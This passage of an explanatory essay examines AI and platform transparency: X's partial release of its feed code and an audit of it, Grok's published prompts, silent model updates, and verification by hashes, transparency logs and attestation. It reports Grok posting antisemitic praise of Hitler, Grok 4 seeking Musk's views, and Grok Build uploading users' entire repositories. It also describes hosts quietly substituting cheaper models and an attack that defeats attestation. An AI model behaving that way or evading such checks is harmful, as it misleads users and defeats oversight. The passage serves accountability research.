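√(0.8 × 0.2/400 + 0.62 × 0.38/100) ≈ 0.052,

or about 5 points. A gap of 18 points is more than three times that, so luck is a poor explanation. If the model got 75% on the secret questions, the gap would be about the size of the standard error and would prove nothing. Small secret sets catch only gross cases, and large ones are expensive to write.

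Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders, the people most likely to notice faults, from checking them. If the secret questions are as faulty as the public tasks that Claude examined, about 26% have a major fault. Outsiders also can't check who has seen the questions. Epoch AI kept most of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, secret from the public, but disclosed only in December 2024 that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders had no way to verify this. Even honest testing gradually reveals the questions, because testing a model on a company's servers requires sending them to the company.

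Several measures reduce the drawbacks of secrecy. An independent reviewer can examine the secret questions under a confidentiality agreement. The owner can publish a cryptographic commitment to the questions before the first test, as the bank could for its lending rule, so that nobody can later swap one without detection. The owner can also replace the questions every year or so and publish the old ones, so that outsiders can still find faults and correct the scores, though about a year late.

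## X's partial release of its recommendation code

The social network X, called Twitter until 2023, has published the code behind its "For You" feed but withheld much of what determines which posts appear there. When the first code came out in March 2023, Elon Musk, who had bought the company five months earlier, promised that any interested person could now "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, tested that promise in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. They tried to trace the feed back to its inputs through the published code, but repeatedly had to stop because X had withheld something they needed.

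### How the feed is put together

When a user opens the feed, X's servers first gather candidate posts, about 1,700 of them in the version that Bekavac and Mayer examined. Some are *in-network*, from accounts the user follows, and the rest are *out-of-network*, from strangers whose posts the user might like. A model then predicts how likely this particular user is to react to each candidate in various ways, such as liking it or replying to it. The program multiplies each probability by a number that reflects how much X values that reaction, and adds up the results:

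score = Σ (reaction weight × probability of that reaction).

Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that look unsafe. Some filters run before scoring and some after. The last stage mixes advertisements and suggested accounts to follow with the highest-scoring posts.

The reaction weights are part of the configuration because X's staff choose them. Despite their name, they are not learned in training. Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2023), noted that the 2023 code didn't include them. Twitter changed them so often that it stored them separately, so it had to publish them separately too.

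Suppose a reader might see either a post with a photograph of a sunset or one asking a provocative question about politics. The table uses invented probabilities and the 2023 reaction weights listed in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

| Reaction | Weight | Photograph: probability | Adds | Question: probability | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
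| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 5% | 0.675 |
| Score | | | 0.255 | | 0.705 |

The question scores much higher than the photograph, although the reader is five times as likely to like the photograph. Its score would be higher still if its author tended to answer replies. According to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a reply that the author then engages with had a weight of 75, so even a 1% chance of one adds 0.75 to the score.

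People have often got these ratios wrong. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* valued a reply at 27 retweets (the old name for reposts), and journalists were still repeating the figure in 2026. In the table, a reply is worth 27 likes, or 13.5 reposts. The higher figure may be a mistake, or it may come from an earlier version of the file, since Narayanan mentions that Twitter revised it soon after the release. A developer quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* concluded that a like counted 30 times as much as a reply, probably by reading the settings of an earlier, simpler ranking stage.

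### What X released, and when

| Date | Main additions | Main things withheld |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Source code for much of the feed; reaction weights in a separate file | Trained models, training data, most code for detecting posts that break the rules |
| September 2025 | Large update to the same repository, with connections to X's language model, Grok | Trained models, current reaction weights, Grok's instructions and label definitions |
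| January 2026 | New repository for a rewritten system | Trained model, training data, reaction weights |
| May 2026 | A small model that outsiders can run; code for classifying posts and placing advertisements | Full-size model, training data |
| August 2026 | Reaction weights; code that limits a post's visibility | Full-size model, training data |

In 2023, Twitter said it had left out anything that would endanger users' safety and privacy or help "bad actors", Social Media Today reported. The release was also hard to use because X supplied build files, which tell a computer how to assemble a program, for most components but not for the whole. X invited the public to suggest improvements and said it was working on tools to transfer them to its internal code, a statement that was unchanged in September 2025.

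Bekavac and Mayer count two substantial updates to this code, in July 2023 and September 2025, so Hutchinson (2026) is a little harsh to write in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that X never updated it. But Musk had said at the outset that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, so for the more than two years between those updates, anyone reading the public code was probably reading an old version of the system.

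X started over with a new repository in January 2026. A model derived from Grok now does most of the ranking, and Musk promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X didn't keep to that schedule, which would have produced at least five sets of changes by the May release. A third-party copy of the repository from after that release records only three. X also withheld the reaction weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), so outsiders could learn less about the scoring from this release than from the one in 2023.

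In May, X (2026) added a small, pre-trained version of its ranking model, called Phoenix. It has two layers, comes in an archive of about 3 gigabytes, and follows the real system's two main steps of finding candidates and then ranking them. Programmers can use it to see how the parts fit together, but not to find out what X would show a particular person, because a much smaller model will make different predictions.

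The August release was the most informative since 2023. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, describes about sixty predictions for each post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but a reply now has 5, copying a post's link has 20 and reporting the post has −234. On likes and replies alone, the question in the example would score 0.27 and the photograph 0.15, compared with 0.695 and 0.235 under the 2023 weights. The reply weight rises to 20 for an original post when its author and the person replying follow each other.

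Users quickly divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes. The formula uses a prediction about one reader and doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. If the model predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance that a reader will report a post, the post loses 0.0234 points for that reader. Coordinated reports might still hurt a post in other ways, for instance by changing what the model learns.

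The program then adjusts the summed scores. To stop one author from filling the feed, it cuts an author's second post to 62.5% of its score, the third to 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the reader follows.

A separate set of rules decides whether a reader may see a post. According to JOPR, it applies 26 more checks to posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow than to posts from accounts they do. The stricter checks include spam detectors that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, which also produces more false alarms. A post can therefore be hidden from people who don't follow its author while followers still see it as usual. This matters for complaints about *shadowbanning*, which means limiting the reach of someone's posts without telling them.

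X also began offering a file that addresses such complaints more directly than any code could. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, people who posted at least ten times in the past month can download it to see whether X has put labels on their account or posts. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, quotes X as wanting people to be able to "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their ...". The file is probably more useful than the source code to most users, who will never open a repository, but they have to trust that its list of labels is complete.

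In July, Musk had announced that X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review, and that outside reviewers would check that the running system used the published code. Ten days later, he gave the date as August, but the Chinese news site IT之家 pointed out in *马斯克推动X全面开源* (2026) that X had not named a licence, an auditor or an audit procedure. X described its August release as the code that affects visibility in the For You feed, which is a small part of a social network's software. It is unclear whether X has since published the rest of the codebase or whether outside reviewers have checked the running system.

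### Tracing the code backwards

Bekavac and Mayer audited the first repository in its 2025 version. They did not examine the repository that X opened in January 2026, so their findings don't describe the system whose weights came out in August. Their audit is still the most careful account of what a large partial release lets an outsider establish. Such audits are rare. In a review they cite, only one of 176 audits of online platforms' algorithms had inspected source code, and none had done so for a recommendation system.

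The repository contains about 615,000 lines of code, spread over dozens of programs that exchange data. Nobody can read that from beginning to end and keep track of it. Bekavac and Mayer therefore started from the finished feed and worked upstream, a method they call a *backwards walk*:

1. They listed the features that X had publicly described as current or new, such as Grok's labels and the paid checkmark.
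2. They found the code that assembles the feed and followed its connections to each of those features.
3. They checked that the running product actually reaches each piece of code, and set aside whatever it does not reach.
4. They traced every input of the remaining code to its origin.
5. They recorded a *dead-end* wherever an origin lay outside the release.

The two auditors based every claim about the code on one fixed version of it, which others can consult, and used X's own statements only to decide where to look. They used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references, then verified the results themselves. With that kind of help, two people can work through a release that would once have needed a large team.

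They sorted what they found into four classes, according to how much a reader can learn.

| Class | What a reader can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | Exactly what the component does | The formula that turns an account's standing into a reputation score |
| II. Parameter-dependent | What it does, but not how strongly | The reduction for posts from strangers, 0.75 unless X has changed it |
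| III. Interface only | That a decision takes place elsewhere and what comes back | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
| IV. Opaque | Only that something exists | The list of "evergreen" posts |

The code for the reputation score can be fully inspected, so anyone can do the calculation without asking X. X measures how central an account is in the network of who follows whom, then calculates 130 + 5.21 × ln(centrality), rounded and kept between 0 and 100. An account with a centrality of 0.0001 gets 82, before a deduction for accounts that follow far more people than follow them. But in the 2025 system, the score can affect the feed only as one input to the ranking model, and the release does not show how the model uses it.

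Bekavac and Mayer illustrated the classes by following one imaginary post through the program. The post is a reply by a user with a paid checkmark, and X might show it to a reader who does not follow that user.

The program finds the reply through one of about 35 sources of posts by strangers. Settings outside the code determine which sources run. The program then checks that the reply is less than 48 hours old and that the reader hasn't seen it, and both rules are fully visible. Next it fetches the author's checkmark status, a score for how well the reply suits the reader's interests and, if that feature is on, Grok's labels. All three come from services that X did not release.

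A ranking model called Navi, also unreleased, then predicts 15 reactions, and the program adds them up using weights set outside the code. Because the post comes from a stranger, the program multiplies the sum by 0.75, and because it is a reply, it multiplies by 0.75 again:

0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625.

If the political question from the earlier example had been such a reply, its score would have fallen from 0.705 to about 0.40. This assumes that X has left both settings at their defaults. Filters may then remove the post if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. If the post is not removed, the program places it in the feed among advertisements and about twenty other kinds of insert.

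A careful reader of the released code learns the order of events and several of the rules, but the most important steps happen outside it. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends, which fall into six groups, in code that runs.

| What is missing | Dead-ends | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking models | 2 | How much does a checkmark change a score? |
| Data and services behind the interest and reputation scores | 2 | How do these scores affect ranking? |
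| Grok's instructions, label definitions and topic codes | 3 | What makes a post "spam" or "low quality"? |
| Lists and account flags that X maintains elsewhere | 3 | Who decides that a post is evergreen? |
| The program behind the feed's video carousel | 1 | Which filters apply to videos? |
| Production settings | 2 | Which reactions does X reward, and which components are on? |

The reaction weights belong to the last group. The 2025 code has 30 of them, and every one defaults to zero. With these defaults, the photograph, the question and every other post on X would score 0, so the real values must come from somewhere else. The settings allow most weights to range from −10,000 to 10,000. A reader can see which reactions X can reward, including taking a screenshot, but not which ones it does reward.

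The default settings also may not show which model X was using. In the 2025 code, Phoenix is an alternative ranking model that is off by default. Four months later, X presented a model of that name as the centre of its system. The release doesn't show whether X switched to Phoenix in between or was already running it for some users when the 2025 code came out.

Step 3 of the backwards walk, the reachability check, turned out to be essential. When X rebuilt the feed in 2025, it left three older versions of the program in the repository, though the new one never calls them. These older versions contain 36 references to settings that the 2025 release doesn't define. X had published all of these settings, with their default values, in July 2023, and had then removed the definitions but not the code that used them. Without the reachability check, the references could be mistaken for 36 more things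 X is hiding.

Some of the leftover code could easily attract press attention, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and websites, and an exemption that let checkmark holders' posts reach strangers more easily. A reader who searched the repository for suspicious words would find both and might report them as current policy. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have made such errors without the check. They propose that platforms publish a list of which parts are in use, which would take X very little effort.

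Their check is also limited because it follows the connections in the released code, which may differ from those in the program on X's servers. They can't say which parts are active, how often any rule applies, or how it affects what people see.

### What outsiders learned

The clearest discovery came from the first release, which showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for readers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. In the two-post example, paying for a checkmark would raise the photograph's score from 0.255 to 1.02 for the photographer's followers, enough to rank it above the question. For other readers, the score would rise to 0.51, which would still leave it below the question.

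Narayanan was not very impressed, since Twitter could have announced the boost instead of burying it in the code. He also warned that doubling a post's score doesn't mean doubling its reach. A post that moves up the feed attracts more reactions, which change later predictions, and only experiments inside the company can measure the outcome. Both points are fair, but Twitter's subscription page advertised priority for subscribers' replies and did not mention their ordinary posts. People learned that ordinary posts were boosted because the code was public, so the release had some value, even if an announcement would have been easier to read.

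Bekavac and Mayer used the repository's history to follow the boost over time. In July 2023, the code also favoured authors who were eligible to sell subscriptions, multiplying their scores by 1.1 or 1.3. By 2025 neither boost was active. The program instead passes the checkmark to the ranking model as one input among many, so it may now help, hurt or make no difference. Readers of the code can no longer tell which without testing the model.

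The 2023 code contained labels for whether a post's author was a Republican, a Democrat or Musk. The labels alone don't prove special treatment, though the developer quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* took them as proof. The 2025 code similarly lets Grok mark a post as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for measurement and doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found that no filter, multiplier or model input in the release uses it.

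They did find that the program can count how many left, right and neutral posts it has shown, and log the totals with the reader's user ID. This logging is off by default. If X has turned it on, the company has a record that someone could use to guess a reader's political interests, and the release doesn't show which other systems can read that record. The code supported X's statement about ranking, but it also revealed a privacy question that nobody could have found by looking at a feed.

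The 2025 release also shows that Grok can label a post as spam, low quality or "slop", but it never defines these terms. Such names can be misleading. As an example, Bekavac and Mayer point to leaked files from Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, in which a "safety blocklist" includes the websites of the BBC and *The New York Times*.

X can also give selected "evergreen" posts extra routes into the pool of candidates, in one case across national borders. The code doesn't show who selects these posts or why. These routes, too, are off by default.

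Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues tested the effects of X's feed without needing its source code. In their experiment with nearly 5,000 users, published in *Nature* and summarised by Nature Asia (2026), turning on the For You feed shifted people's political opinions towards more conservative views, and the change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. The For You feed showed more conservative posts and gave less prominence to traditional news organisations. The researchers could not determine the cause from outside. It might be the choice of candidate posts, the reaction weights, the paid checkmarks or simply what users respond to. An audit could help separate these explanations, if auditors could get past the dead ends in the released code.

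Narayanan argues that most large platforms rank posts by predicted reactions, following a well-known template, so outsiders would learn little from the code. They would learn more from the configuration, the trained models and the way users and the system influence each other. He adds that two different programs trained on the same data will behave much more alike than one program trained on two different datasets.

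John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was harsher, calling the code "redacted" in an interview with Engadget a few weeks after the January 2026 release. He said such releases give "a pretense" of transparency because nobody can use them for real oversight. Anil Dash, a technology writer and executive, made a similar complaint about the 2023 code in Fortune's *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers jeers confusion* (2023), calling it "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo".

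X has since answered part of Thickstun's criticism by publishing the reaction weights and the visibility rules. He also observed that decisions are moving from readable rules into neural networks that even X's engineers may not understand, and that point has become stronger. The 2023 release included training code for a detector of abusive posts, so a researcher with access to the model could have studied how it classified them. By 2025, Grok was supplying such judgments from outside the released code. Thickstun described auditing with these releases as "not really possible at all", but that goes too far. Bekavac and Mayer's audit is limited, but it established several facts about X that outsiders had no other way to learn.

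### Reasons for withholding

X deserves some credit for releasing part of its recommendation code, since no law required it to and neither Meta nor YouTube has published comparable code for its feed. X's reasons for withholding the rest are stronger for some parts than for others.

Privacy is the best reason for withholding the training data and the models. X trains its ranking models on records of what individual people liked, read and ignored. Narayanan, who is otherwise critical, accepts that publishing the models or the data would violate users' privacy, and he considers this an inherent limit on what a social network can release. That limit may be less absolute than he thought in 2023, because X has since released a small trained model. But privacy is not a reason to withhold the reaction weights, which are a few dozen numbers that contain no information about individual users.

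For those, X was presumably concerned that people would game the ranking. Someone who knows that a reply counts as much as ten likes will write posts that people feel compelled to answer, and errors and insults are very effective at drawing replies. Groups can also agree to react to each other's posts. A platform can counter this by giving more weight to reactions that are hard to solicit or fake, though these are not always the ones that show a reader valued the post.

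Secrecy may do little to prevent gaming. The January 2026 release contained no weights, but users still posted long threads of advice on how to rank higher, and Thickstun said the code could not support their conclusions. People who post for a living will experiment whether or not X publishes anything. Narayanan argues that the risk of gaming is no objection in principle to openness, because a platform can detect manipulation and adjust its system, although he doubted that Twitter still had enough engineers to do it. X published the weights in August, seven months after withholding them on security grounds. Either the danger was smaller than the company had suggested, or it decided that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk.

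The argument is stronger for the systems that catch spam and abuse. If a spammer knew that a filter removed any account sending more than 50 identical messages an hour, the spammer would send 49. Publishing such a threshold reveals exactly how much people can do without being caught, while publishing reaction weights reveals only which reactions X favours. X could reasonably publish its rule of hiding spam from strangers, keep the spam detector private, and have an outsider help test the detector's error rate. Researchers face the same problem on a small scale, and Bekavac and Mayer left out of their audit any detail that would mainly help people optimise their posts.

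The remaining reason for withholding material is to protect trade secrets. This reason is stronger for the ranking models and the results of years of experiments than for the overall design, which is hardly a secret if most platforms use the same template. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders cannot judge whether commercial or security reasons justify a particular omission, because the evidence would be in the part that X has omitted. Someone with legal authority has to examine that part to decide whether the omission is justified.

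### What European law lets people demand

The European Union's Digital Services Act provides that authority. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. These platforms must assess and reduce the *systemic risks* of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and the Act specifically names the design of recommendation systems as a source of risk. It gives different people different rights:

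| Who | What they can demand |
|---|---|
| Users | A plain-language account of the main factors behind recommendations, and at least one feed that does not rely on profiling them |
| Regulators | An explanation of the design and logic of the recommendation system |
| Vetted researchers | Non-public data that they need to study systemic risks, under formal controls |

According to Bekavac and Mayer, the relevant article doesn't list source code among the things researchers can request, but it doesn't exclude it either. Platforms have usually met their duties with documents, audit reports and negotiated access to data. A researcher who requested code would be testing whether the law covers it.

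A partial release makes such a request much easier to write. Without the 2025 code, a researcher could only have asked X in general terms whether it favours paying users. With the code, she can ask for the scores the ranking model gives to pairs of posts that are identical except for the author's checkmark, which would answer the question without revealing any user's data. Bekavac and Mayer suggest similar requests for each mechanism they could not resolve. For the political labels, they would ask for Grok's instructions and definitions, its accuracy on each label, the actual setting of the logging switch, and a list of the systems that read the logs.

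Grok is a language model and may label the same post differently if run twice, so an auditor would not be able to reproduce a past decision even with its instructions and weights. X stores each label Grok produces, and the feed uses the stored copy. Auditors will therefore need samples of the stored labels as well as the means to generate new ones.

The answers could have legal consequences. European and US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but Bekavac and Mayer argue that this protection does not cover a platform's own design decisions. By that reasoning, if a regulator could trace a harm to a boost for paying customers, X could not blame its users. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues that posts with a paid boost are advertisements, which X would have to label.

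In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. The first was the design of its checkmark, which looks like proof of identity but requires only a subscription. The second concerned its public archive of advertisements, and the third was its failure to give researchers the access to data that the Act requires. X was breaking the rules on compulsory access while presenting its voluntary releases as a model of transparency.

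The Commission has also ordered X to preserve material about its algorithms and the spread of illegal content, and extended the order to the end of 2026, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's X to open source new algorithm in seven days*. X changes its settings often, so an investigator who wants to know why a post spread in January needs January's reaction weights, which the public repository didn't contain.

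## Checking that the published parts are the ones in use

X has promised that outside reviewers will compare its published code with the code on its servers. Few companies promise even that, so readers of a published part of an AI system usually have to assume that the company is running the same version. Outsiders later learned that this assumption was wrong for X's chatbot Grok.

### Grok's published prompts

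On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to posts about other subjects. Grok's developer, xAI, said that someone had bypassed its review process early that morning and changed the system prompt without authorisation. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reported that xAI did not disclose who. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. Anthropic had been publishing the prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, although Neowin called xAI's move a first for a leading AI company.

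Late on 7 July, xAI updated the software behind the account. Over the following hours, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". People looking for the cause turned to the published prompt. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, guessed that the problem was a passage telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

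A few days later, xAI blamed different lines, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. They included "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the sentence about offending people had never appeared in the published prompts. His own guess, based on the public file, had been reasonable but identified the wrong lines. The fault was in unpublished code that selected which instructions to load.

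Willison recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it put a new prompt into use, because its manual process was "clearly not adequate for the job". In January 2026, an Ars Technica article, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, noted that xAI had last updated its published safety rules two months before. At the end of May, the software directory SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org* listed the latest change to the repository as six months old. Both point to a last update in November 2025. An outsider can't tell from the repository whether xAI had left its prompts unchanged since then or had stopped publishing the changes.

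Even an old prompt can be informative. According to the Ars Technica article, the safety rules prohibited helping anyone who clearly wanted to exploit children sexually, but also instructed Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for pictures of young women. Readers could criticise that choice without waiting for it to cause harm. But of the eight developers compared in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts of their main chatbots. Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools, and do not apply to customers who use Claude through its API, the interface for other programs.

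### What a prompt cannot explain

In the same week of July 2025, users noticed from the searches displayed in the app that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's posts on X before answering a controversial question. The published prompt did not tell it to do so. According to xAI, when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that as xAI's product it should look up what the company or Musk had said. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI fixed this by adding an instruction to the system prompt to form answers independently of Musk's stated beliefs. Anyone could read the new text on GitHub.

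The habit came from the weights, or at least from how they responded to an ordinary prompt. The same goes for the MechaHitler episode. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who objected that a small change to the prompt would not push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, the old instructions only triggered behavior that training had made possible. To find the lines responsible, xAI removed instructions and compared the results. An outsider with the weights could have repeated that experiment and given the same instructions to another model to see whether it behaved as badly. Outsiders could try the lines on the version of Grok xAI sold through its API, but they would not know whether it had the same weights as the one on X.

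A setting on the company's servers can matter as much as the prompt. In July 2026, security researchers found that Grok Build, a programming assistant, was uploading users' entire code repositories. In one test, the task needed 192 kilobytes and the program sent 5.1 gibibytes. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, turned off the uploads through a setting on its servers and published the program's source code under an open-source licence. Readers found the upload function still in the code. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that the company could in theory turn it on again without updating anything on users' computers. Musk had promised to delete the data already collected, but outsiders could not confirm that the company had done so.

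### Silent updates

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined how widespread such problems are across the industry. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects how an AI system behaves for its users and that its provider does not disclose. The change may be to the weights, the system prompt, the safety filters, or the rules that decide which model answers each question.

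They scored nine companies that offer their own models and seven *hosts*, which run other companies' models for paying customers. The scorecard has 29 questions, with four more for hosts. The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. These are some of the practices they looked for:

| Practice | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts a version number or date in the names of its models | 9 |
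| Publishes numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Documents names that always refer to one fixed version | 5 |
| Publishes a list of which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact version that it tested for safety | 1 |
| Lets an outsider link a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 covers models it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but programmers request a dated version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not specify which dated version its results are for. Anthropic did better by naming the version it tested, but its customers still have to take the company's word that the same version is answering them, with the same system prompt and filters.

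A general name lets programmers get improvements without changing their code. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and over nineteen months the name referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases. Suppose the hypothetical bank had tested deepseek-chat on its refusal letters in June 2024 and found that it always mentioned the right of appeal. A year later, the bank's program would still have requested deepseek-chat and received letters without any error message, but a different model would have written them. DeepSeek recorded the upgrades in its release notes, so they weren't silent by Abraham and Bucknall's own definition, and the bank would have missed them only if nobody there read the notes. But the notes wouldn't have revealed an undisclosed change to a filter.

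A model can also differ from one host to another. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters that OpenAI does not apply to the same models. Numerical precision can also affect a model's answers, but only Together AI, of the seven hosts, stated the precision at which it ran each model.

One person did all the scoring. The co-author audited the evidence but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. This uncertainty affects the ranking more than the zero at the bottom of the table, because a single counterexample would refute the zero and both researchers looked for one. A low score shows that a company discloses little, but it is not evidence of misconduct.

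Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers log every change to a prompt, filter or routing rule within a fixed period, and repeat their safety tests after any large change in what the system can do. This would help customers of honest companies a great deal. But the log would still be the company's own account of what it runs, and checking it requires other tools.

### Hashes and reproducible builds

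The simplest of these tools is a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A user who downloads a model can check its weights by calculating the file's hash on her own computer and comparing it with the hash the developer published. If the two match, her file is identical to the developer's, and because she runs that file herself, she also knows which weights produce her answers.

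When a model runs on someone else's server, the user has no file to calculate a hash from. The host can send her the published hash whatever model it is running. She could instead choose a random number and ask for the hash of the weights with that number attached, which the host couldn't look up in advance. A correct reply would prove that the host had access to a copy of the weights, but not that it used them to answer her next question.

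Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each model version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the model is bit-identical to the one she tested. This claim is slightly too strong, because she still relies on Replicate's own servers to report which version they used. Identifying versions by hash does solve the deepseek-chat problem, since an honest host can't reuse a hash for a different model.

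Programs raise a further difficulty, because people read source code while computers usually run a compiled version of it. Compilers often insert the date or folder names into their output, so two people who compile the same source code can get files with different hashes even though neither has tampered with anything. In a *reproducible build*, the developers remove these accidental differences so that anyone can compile the published source and check that the result matches the program the company distributes. This kind of comparison would have exposed the extra code in the malicious Ultralytics releases.

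People usually can't check a large model's weights this way. Retraining the model would cost far too much, and rounding differences between processors, which changed AlphaFold 3's predictions, would also change the weights. A hash can therefore identify a set of weights without showing which data or code produced them.

### Public logs and Code Verify

A company could also publish a hash that matches the code most people receive, and send different code to a chosen group. Web applications make this easy because the browser downloads their code again on each visit. *Accountable JavaScript Code Delivery* (Esiyok, Berrang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an email provider whose server turns off encryption for one range of internet addresses. An auditor connecting from outside that range would see only the proper code.

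A *transparency log* makes such targeting much harder to hide. It is a public list of released versions. The company can add entries, but nobody can remove them. The log's operator regularly publishes one hash calculated from all the entries, so altering an old entry would change the hash. Observers compare the hashes they receive to check that everyone sees the same list. A company can still release harmful code, but it has to do so in public and can't deny it later.

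Meta's Code Verify extension uses a related arrangement for WhatsApp Web, the version of the messaging service that runs in a browser. Whenever Meta releases new code, it sends the code's hash to Cloudflare, a separate company that handles traffic for many websites. When a user with the extension opens WhatsApp Web, the extension calculates the hash of the code WhatsApp sent, compares it with the hash from Cloudflare, and warns the user if they differ.

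The user has to trust Cloudflare to give everybody the same hash and not to help Meta deceive anyone. She also has to trust her browser and the extension. Meta wrote the extension, although its source code is public. A match shows that she has the same code as other users, but it does not show whether that code is safe. Meta does not publish WhatsApp Web's readable source, so researchers have to study the compressed code that browsers receive.

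Esiyok and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, designed a more demanding protocol and built a prototype. The developer signs a list of all the code on a page and enters it in a transparency log, and the server signs what it sends to each visitor. A visitor who receives code that differs from the list can then prove to others that the server sent it.

Code Verify is useful because WhatsApp encrypts messages on the user's device, so the browser can examine the code that protects them. A chatbot's weights and system prompt stay on the server, where a browser extension can't examine them.

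### Attestation and Private Cloud Compute

Examining a server requires help from its hardware. In *attestation*, a chip in the server produces a signed statement of what the machine has loaded:

1. As the server starts, the chip calculates a hash of each piece of software before it runs.
2. The chip signs these hashes, along with an encryption key for that server, using a secret key that its manufacturer has certified.
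3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the hashes in a public log of approved software.
4. If it finds them, it encrypts the request so that only that server can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone to handle. The phone sends a request only to servers whose software is in Apple's transparency log. Apple publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it and run it on a Mac, and has released the source code of some components important for security. A researcher can therefore check whether the logged software stores users' requests, and the phone checks that the server is running that software.

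Users still rely mostly on Apple, which designs the servers' chips, certifies their keys, operates the log and writes the phone software that does the checking. They also depend on independent researchers to examine what Apple publishes. The system makes cheating riskier, because Apple could not quietly install different software on its servers without either entering it in the log or defeating its own hardware. Private Cloud Compute is meant to protect privacy, and verifying every hash doesn't show whether the model gives good answers.

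Other hosts can use processors from Intel, AMD or Nvidia that offer attestation, so that the customer trusts the chip maker instead of the host. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider this a promising way to prove which model a host is running, needing much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, which are still very slow for large language models. But hosts have to adopt it, and it assumes that they can't tamper with their own machines. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server, such as a dishonest host, could use less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the keys that sign attestations.

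Attestation also covers only what the chip measures. If a company had attested to Grok's program and weights but loaded the system prompt from a database afterwards, the signature would still have been valid during the 16 hours when the old instructions were active. The measurement would have to include prompts and settings to help detect such faults.

### Recognising a model by its answers

Outsiders can only study the text a host returns, unless the host cooperates. Hosts of open-weight models have a financial reason to substitute something cheaper to run. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8 bits. This reduction in precision, called *quantization*, usually changes the answers only slightly. Some customers would accept it for a lower price, but others are paying for the full model.

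Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually identify their family and developer, but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. Models also often identified themselves as Meta's LLaMA when given a system prompt containing that claim.

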